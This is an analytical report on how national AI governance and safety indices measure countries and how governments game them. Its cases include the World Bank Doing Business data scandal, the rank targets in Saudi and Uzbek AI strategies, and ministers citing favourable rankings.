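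An AI testing institute is too small to affect national figures from LinkedIn. If a country had 30 million LinkedIn members and its institute employed 30 researchers, they would make up 0.0001 percent of the members. Stanford HAI publishes AI talent concentration to two decimal places, so the institute would need about 3,000 researchers to raise the figure by 0.01 percentage points.

Job advertisements have the same problem, and they also rarely distinguish people who test models from people who build them. An engineer who checks whether a model can help attackers needs many of the same skills as one who trains it, so both count as demand for machine learning. Usage records show how many people a failure could affect, so they measure the need for safety capacity rather than its supply. The United Arab Emirates leads Microsoft's ranking of AI use but came 19th of 40 in the safety index.

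Counts of safety research are a partial exception. The safety index counts safety papers in a computer science database, using keywords and an AI model to identify them. The eight countries listed as having safety institutes were all among the 12 largest producers of these papers, which makes sense because institutes need researchers to recruit. But Germany had no institute on the list, although it produced slightly more papers (1,816) than Britain (1,772). China produced more than five times as many papers as Britain, but its published record of testing frontier models is much thinner than that of Britain's AISI.

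Dividing a country's safety papers by its total AI papers makes the measure worse. Singapore ranks first, with safety papers making up 9.1 percent of its AI research. Saudi Arabia follows with 8.3 percent and the Emirates with 7.7 percent. Saudi Arabia's share is only 217 papers, and neither it nor the Emirates had a safety institution on the list. The definition also includes privacy and data security, so an expert on encrypting medical records may count as much as someone who tests frontier models.

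LinkedIn profiles could be more useful for following individual careers. Their records of job changes could show whether an institute's testers are leaving for AI companies. That would be a warning for a government, but it requires a list of specific employers instead of a national average.

### The case for counting rules

One defence of these indices is that enforcement requires published rules. An official can't fine a company under a law that doesn't exist, and a citizen wrongly refused a benefit by an algorithm can't appeal without a right to do so. Adeleke and colleagues also archive their public sources, so a government or critic can check a disputed score. A judgement about a regulator's competence would be much harder to verify. The World Economic Forum's *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI* (2025) makes a similar case for AGILE as a comparative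 snapshot of where legal frameworks, institutions and safeguards are and aren't developing.

This is a good argument for trusting low scores. If researchers who know the language and the legal system find no rule on AI safety, the government probably has little specific authority to act. High scores are less informative, because a country can meet a precondition without doing anything further. The EU-Africa Chamber's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People* reports that the average number of index topics covered by a country's frameworks rose from 2.5 to 4.7 between editions. In the Global South, 78 percent of these frameworks are non-binding, compared with 42 percent in the Global North. Some governments may also write rules partly to improve their rank.

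Some safety capacity can also exist without rules, since AISI tests models through voluntary agreements. Adeleke and colleagues state that their index does not directly assess whether the measures work. An independent audit found that the index's ranks stayed fairly stable when the auditors changed the formula, especially at the top and bottom. But every version used the same indicators, so the audit could not show whether those indicators measure oversight.

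Some evidence of working oversight is as public as a statute, including AISI's evaluations and its account of its own incident. An index could count the evaluations of advanced models that a public body has published in the past year, how many took place before release, and how many orders or fines regulators have issued. It could also record whether the law can compel a developer to give access. Adeleke and colleagues already hold evidence on 828 government initiatives and could start by recording which led to a test, an inspection or a penalty. Such counts would miss secret work by intelligence agencies, and most of the 135 countries would probably score close to zero. Small countries could earn credit for joint testing, such as the international exercise on AI agents that AISI reported in July 2025.

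## Do governments game AI rankings?

When an index gives points for written rules, a government can raise its score by writing some, whether or not it enforces them. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its usual wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A national AI strategy, for instance, may be a fair sign that a government takes AI seriously, but only while few governments write one to raise their score.

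Gaming a ranking can mean that a government falsifies data, adopts an easy measure that earns points (such as an unfunded strategy), publicises only the index that ranks it highest, or presses the publisher to change a score or method. Only falsifying data is always dishonest. A government that complains to a publisher, for example, may be right that its score is wrong.

### How China kept 78th place

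The best-documented case of a manipulated country ranking is the World Bank's Doing Business report, which scored countries on how easily a firm could do things such as start up, borrow and pay taxes. The Bank's board hired the law firm WilmerHale to find out how false figures had got into the 2018 and 2020 editions. The firm's lawyers collected about five million documents, reviewed 80,000 of them and interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021) presents their findings.

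In 2017 the Bank was negotiating with its member governments for more capital, and China's support mattered. From May, Chinese officials complained that their country's 78th place did not reflect its reforms. The October draft ranked China 85th, because although its score had improved, countries with similar scores had improved more.

Aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, asked how China would rank if its data included Hong Kong's, and the answer was 70th. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, ruled this out for political reasons. The team next considered scoring China on the better of Beijing and Shanghai, but the same rule would have raised other countries' scores too. A few managers then looked for data points that were open to "reasonable question" and could be changed without affecting the rest of the report. They changed three, on starting a business, legal rights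 in lending, and paying taxes. China's score rose by nearly one point, and the country returned to 78th.

A change of one point out of 100 moved a country seven places because countries in the middle of such a ranking have almost equal scores, as they do in AI indices. The managers could also defend at least one of the changes because experts disagreed about the effect of the Chinese lending law. An index of AI governance depends on many similar judgements.

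Machen and colleagues blamed pressure from Kim's staff, from Georgieva and from her adviser Simeon Djankov, though they found no proof that Kim had ordered the changes. Djankov denied any part in revising the report. Georgieva, by then head of the IMF, said in a statement (IMF, 2021) that she disagreed fundamentally with the findings about her role. The IMF's board reviewed the matter and kept her on (Kurtenbach, 2021, *IMF backs Kristalina Georgieva after report she had ranking data manipulated*). It concluded that the evidence "did not conclusively demonstrate" that she had acted improperly.

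Machen and colleagues also stressed that they were not accusing Chinese officials of misconduct. Many governments complained about their ranks, and Kim said he gave them all the same answer. The case therefore shows that a ranked government can benefit from false data without supplying any, if the publisher needs something from that government.

### Three more countries and a conflict of interest

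The 2020 edition, published in October 2019, had false data for three more countries. The table compares what the Bank first published with its corrections, as reported in BloombergQuint's *World Bank Corrects Country Rankings After Probe of Altered Data*.

| Country | Edition | As first published | As corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2018 | 78th | 85th |
| Saudi Arabia | 2020 | most improved economy | not the most improved |
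| United Arab Emirates | 2020 | 16th | 16th, with a slightly lower score |
| Azerbaijan | 2020 | outside the ten most improved | among the ten most improved |

Jordan headed the draft list of improvers, with Saudi Arabia second. According to Machen and colleagues, Djankov, by then a director in the Bank's research arm, told the team to find a way to move Jordan out of first place. A staff member went to Jordan and found its data correct, so the team raised Saudi Arabia's score instead. It added a point for legal rights and cut the recorded time that firms needed to comply with value-added tax. The team also changed the figure for the Emirates because it had a similar tax system.

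Azerbaijan lost points after Djankov suspected its government of influencing the local businesspeople who supplied the Bank's data. The team checked and confirmed most of the country's reforms, but he had three of them left out of the published edition. He also brought forward a change of method after learning that it would lower Azerbaijan's score. His suspicion may have been wrong, but any index that relies on local respondents is vulnerable to this kind of influence.

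Saudi Arabia had also paid the Bank for advice, some of it on subjects that Doing Business scored. In a speech in Saudi Arabia in January 2019, Djankov had predicted that the advice would bring large gains in the ranking. Members of the Doing Business team described lobbying by colleagues who advised governments. Machen and colleagues warned that such contracts can give the impression of "a pay-to-play scheme".

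### The end of Doing Business and its successor

Staff reported the irregularities internally in June 2020, more than two and a half years after the first one. Some told the investigators they had feared retaliation. The Bank paused the next edition and published a review of the affected data and an internal audit that December (World Bank 2020). It ended the ranking on September 16, 2021, a day after the date on WilmerHale's report (World Bank 2021). The economist Paul Romer, who was responsible for the 2017 edition, writes in *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal* that events confirmed his concern that the rankings were easy to manipulate.

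The World Bank launched Business Ready (B-READY) in October 2024 to replace Doing Business, starting with 50 economies. The foreign-investment publication fDi Intelligence reports that the first edition drew on more than 2,500 experts and 29,000 businesses. Doing Business relied on experts to describe what the rules required. For B-READY, according to the World Bank's *General Methodology*, the Bank also surveys firms about what happens in practice and publishes the detailed data so that outsiders can recalculate the scores. Governments may meet the B-READY team, but the Bank does not let them change data in those meetings, and it shares a schedule of every meeting.

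A government can look through the project's 1,200 published indicators for the easiest ones to improve, and one of the three parts of the score covers laws on paper. The project's director, Norman Loayza, therefore went too far when he told fDi Intelligence that the size of the exercise makes gaming "nearly impossible". The firm surveys are probably better protection than size, because a ministry would have to mislead or intimidate hundreds of businesses to change the result.

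### Rank targets in AI strategies

No inquiry on this scale seems to have examined an AI index. It is well documented, however, that governments want to rise in these indices. Chatham House, a British think tank, wrote in 2023 that for many states this "has even become a matter of policy", but it did not name any when making this claim. Saudi Arabia and Uzbekistan are two clear examples.

Saudi Arabia launched its national strategy in October 2020, aiming to be among the top 15 countries in AI by 2030, Sharma reports in *Saudi Arabia unveils national strategy for data and AI*. The English text published by the Saudi Data and AI Authority, *National Strategy for Data & AI* (2020), lists nine targets for 2030, but not a top-15 place. Two of the nine are ranks: a top-ten place in the Open Data Index and a top-20 place in peer-reviewed publications. The others include 15,000 local specialists,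 300 start-ups and about 75 billion riyals ($20 billion) of investment. Rank targets were a small part of a plan that also set measurable domestic goals. The top-15 target is the weakest of the rank targets because it doesn't specify an index, so a government could later choose whichever one suited it.

Uzbekistan's presidential resolution *On the approval of the Strategy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets four targets for 2030, including a place in the top 50 of Oxford Insights' Government AI Readiness Index. The resolution makes the minister of digital technologies personally accountable for carrying out its provisions.

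Five months later the state company UZINFOCOM invited bids for services to "optimize the position" of the country in AI rankings. According to UZINFOCOM's *Requirements for the preparation, submission, and review of proposals* (2025), the contractor would help provide data for missing and underperforming indicators, promote the country's AI work in foreign media and work with ranking organisations to keep its entry accurate. It would also train officials and recommend policies on research and skills. Bidders needed at least three years' experience of similar services, so UZINFOCOM evidently expected to find firms already doing this work.

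Much of the work governments do to improve their rankings is legitimate. Missing data can lower a country's rank unfairly, as Oxford Insights suspects happened to China, and supplying the figures corrects the error. But a contractor hired to improve a country's rank has little reason to look for data that would lower it.

### An index publisher that advises governments

Uzbekistan ranked 87th in the Oxford Insights index in 2023, 70th in 2024 and 62nd in 2025, according to the Government of Uzbekistan's *Uzbekistan has risen 25 places in two years* (2025). Oxford Insights, which publishes the index and also does consulting, began working with the Uzbek government in 2024. The Government of Uzbekistan's *Uzbekistan Advances 25 Positions in Global AI Readiness Ranking* (2026) says the cooperation produced documents on AI in public services, ethics, procurement and data exchange, and that the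 two sides discussed opening an Oxford Insights office in the country.

This resembles the conflict of interest that Machen and colleagues described at the World Bank, though on a much smaller scale. There is no evidence that Oxford Insights changed a score for Uzbekistan, and it isn't clear whether the government paid for the work. But even if both sides care only about good policy, a government that takes advice from an index's publisher will probably earn more points, because the publisher knows which documents the index counts.

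The pillar scores fit this explanation. Trend, an Azerbaijani news agency, reports Uzbekistan's 2025 results as follows.

| Pillar | Uzbekistan's score |
|---|---|
| Policy capacity | 88.50 |
| Governance | 79.13 |
| Public sector adoption | 64.42 |
| AI infrastructure | 45.87 |
| Resilience | 39.61 |
| Development and diffusion | 38.75 |

Uzbekistan does best on policy and governance, where documents count most, and worst on development and diffusion, which depend on the work of firms and researchers. A government sincerely pursuing reform might have the same profile in its first years, because plans come before results. The change of method in 2025 also makes it hard to tell how much of that year's eight-place rise came from the country's own actions.

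Policy documents can raise a country's ranking only to a limited extent. Uzbekistan can gain at most 11.5 more points on policy capacity, so to climb further it will probably have to improve on the pillars where it scores below 46. Egypt has a perfect 100 on policy capacity, along with Britain, Serbia and Australia, but ranks 51st overall with 57.5 points, according to Middle East AI News' *Egypt ranks first in Africa for government AI readiness*. Uzbekistan scored 54.7 overall, so it is about three points short of its top-50 target.

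### Strategies written for the index

Levy Yeyati goes further than Chatham House, arguing that governments "invest for the index" in ways that can harm their own countries. He says the Emirates created high-profile AI ministries and recruited foreign talent partly to climb innovation rankings, while Brazil and Chile worked on ethical frameworks that earned them little recognition. He also says several Latin American countries have published strategies, often in English, to gain visibility in indices even when they had almost no money to carry them out.

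Levy Yeyati calls the evidence for this last claim anecdotal and gives no count of strategies with and without budgets. He also largely infers governments' motives, and a country might recruit AI researchers simply because it wants them. He dates the Saudi strategy to 2024, although the government launched it in 2020. In the more cautious version published in March 2026, he writes that flaws in the indices "might incentivize" such behaviour.

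The claim could be tested by looking at how much governments budgeted and spent on each strategy, and at when they adopted it. Uzbekistan's strategy came with an interest-free loan of $50 million for AI over five years, so it at least had funding. If governments write strategies for an index, an unusual number should appear shortly before its data cutoff, or soon after a publisher starts to count them. Uzbekistan adopted its strategy in October 2024, and the 2024 Oxford Insights edition, as reported by Tashkent Times, listed the country with Ghana, Nigeria, Sri Lanka and Zambia as having formalised their AI plans that year.

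A single well-timed AI strategy is weak evidence of gaming, because governments also adopt strategies for other reasons. SDAIA counted around 50 governments that had written or begun one in the two to three years before October 2020, when interest in AI was rising everywhere. A convincing test would compare the dates of AI strategies with those of similar plans that no index counted.

### Choosing which index to cite

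Selective citation is the easiest behaviour to document because it happens in public. Storyboard18's *India clearly among global AI leaders, says IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw* (2026) reports that at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, IMF Managing Director Georgieva sorted countries into those that make AI, those that watch, and those that don't yet understand what is happening. Vaishnaw objected that India belonged in the first group. According to ThePrint's *Ashwini Vaishnaw rejects IMF Managing Director's suggestion* (2026), he said that he didn't know the IMF's criteria but that Stanford placed India third in AI penetration, preparedness and talent. Business Standard's *India is in top tier of AI economies, not second rung* quotes him in nearly the same words, and the Indian government's website confirms the setting, so there is little doubt that the exchange took place.

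India did rank third in Stanford's Vibrancy Tool, but the tool measures total AI activity and has no score for preparedness, which the IMF's index measures. The minister therefore answered a claim about preparedness with a ranking of activity. Georgieva's grouping was also loose, because the IMF's own documentation advises against using its scores to rank countries.

Saudi officials and media have likewise picked out favourable results. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia Earns Top Marks in Global AI Index for National Strategy* reports that the country ranked first for government strategy, one part of the Tortoise index, and second in a Stanford measure of public awareness. In August 2026 the communications ministry (MCIT) published *World Bank 2026 Report Highlights Saudi Arabia's Progress in AI Investment*, on the country's top-ten ranking for private AI investment.

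The indices disagree so much that almost any government can find a favorable ranking to cite. If seven indices ranked countries at random, a given country would have a 79 percent chance (1 − 0.8⁷) of placing in the top fifth of at least one. Real indices partly agree, which lowers the chance, but each also ranks countries on several components, which raises it. A government's boast about a single index is therefore very weak evidence of its AI capability, even when the figure is correct.

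### Which indicators a government could move

Public records show that governments have set official targets for their AI rankings, that one has issued a tender to improve its rank, that a ranked government has cooperated with a publisher, and that ministers have quoted flattering results. It is plausible that governments also adopt empty policies to gain points, but this is an inference. No public evidence shows that a government has falsified data for an AI index or that a publisher has altered a score under pressure. That is only modestly reassuring, because the false Doing Business data went unreported for years.

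Because direct evidence is lacking, the table rates how easily a government could move each kind of indicator if it tried. The ratings are judgements based on how the indicators work.

| Indicator | What a government could do | How easily |
|---|---|---|
| Published strategies and guidelines | Write one | Very easily |
| Open-data portals | Upload many files, useful or not | Easily |
| Skills on LinkedIn profiles | Ask officials and students to list AI skills | Easily in a small country |
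| Share of people using AI | Give away subscriptions | With moderate spending |
| Executives' opinions | Run a publicity campaign or lean on respondents | With difficulty |
| Count of notable models | Fund a laboratory or a joint project | With difficulty |
| Best model's lag behind the leaders | Build a better model | Hardly at all without real ability |

Publishing a national AI strategy is the clearest way for a government to game a ranking. Having one added 4.4 points to a country's total score in Stanford's November 2024 ranking, enough to move many countries several places. The advantage disappears when every country has a strategy, as in the AGILE Index, so gaming distorts comparisons most when only some governments do it.

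Governments could also influence platform data, though no documented case has come to light. Suppose a country has two million LinkedIn members, 1 percent of whom count as AI talent, and its civil service asks 5,000 other members to take a short course and list two AI engineering skills. The country's AI talent concentration would rise to 1.25 percent, above Germany's 1.15 percent. A real training programme would have the same effect, so the indicator can't distinguish the two. Saudi Arabia, for example, plans to give 40 percent of its workforce basic training in data and AI.

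Free subscriptions are a less clear-cut case. In Microsoft's ranking for the first quarter of 2026, 0.8 percentage points separated 20th place from 24th. A country with four million working-age people would need 32,000 more users to close that gap, and their subscriptions would cost about $7.7 million a year at $20 a month. A subscription would help the country's ranking only if the recipient didn't already use AI and their new use showed up in Microsoft's Windows records. New users might well benefit, so the policy could be worth the money even if a minister chose it to improve the ranking.

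Model output is the hardest indicator to fake, but a government can raise its count of notable models more easily than it can improve the quality of its best one. A model counts for a country if it has a single co-author there, so a ministry could gain a model by funding a researcher on a foreign team. One model would be enough to match the count of Britain or France.

### Can the pressure do good?

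A ranking can also push a government to improve. In *The Power of Ranking* (2019), the political scientists Rush Doshi, Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons argued that the World Bank's Doing Business ranking changed regulations around the world, even though the Bank had no authority over them. They found that governments responded to public rankings, and that some reorganised their bureaucracies to do better. They also ran an experiment with American portfolio managers to examine whether the rankings affected how investors saw a country. Their main case study was India, where several ministries worked for years to raise the country's rank and the government began ranking its own states.

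On this account, Uzbekistan's target could be a good thing, because a minister who has to reach the top 50 has a reason to seek money and cooperation from colleagues who would otherwise ignore AI policy. But evidence that governments change the rules an index counts is weaker than evidence that firms or citizens benefit. The study also came out before the Bank disclosed the false data.

In 2012, President Vladimir Putin ordered his government to raise Russia's Doing Business ranking by 100 places. Russia rose from 125th in 2010 to 28th in 2019, but fDi Intelligence reports that fewer new businesses opened over the same period and more failed. Many other things hurt the Russian economy in those years, including sanctions and low oil prices, so the reforms may still have helped. But they did not produce the growth in new businesses that a rise of almost 100 places would lead one to expect.

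Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock, who study why government reforms fail, call changes of this kind isomorphic mimicry. An organisation copies the outward form of a successful one without learning to do its work. For example, a country might create an anti-corruption agency that looks like Denmark's but never secures a conviction. The copy brings legitimacy and donors' money, which reduces the pressure to build something that works. Pritchett and Mary Hallward-Driemeier (2015) found evidence of a gap between form and practice in Doing Business itself. The times it gave for steps such as getting a construction permit had little relation to the times reported by firms in the same country.

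Both accounts can be true, since a ranking may cause real reform where officials can carry it out and mimicry where they can't. Checking results that the index doesn't count can distinguish the two. In Uzbekistan, for example, the president's strategy calls for 10 percent of the services on the government's online portal to be based on AI by 2030, which outsiders could check by using the portal.
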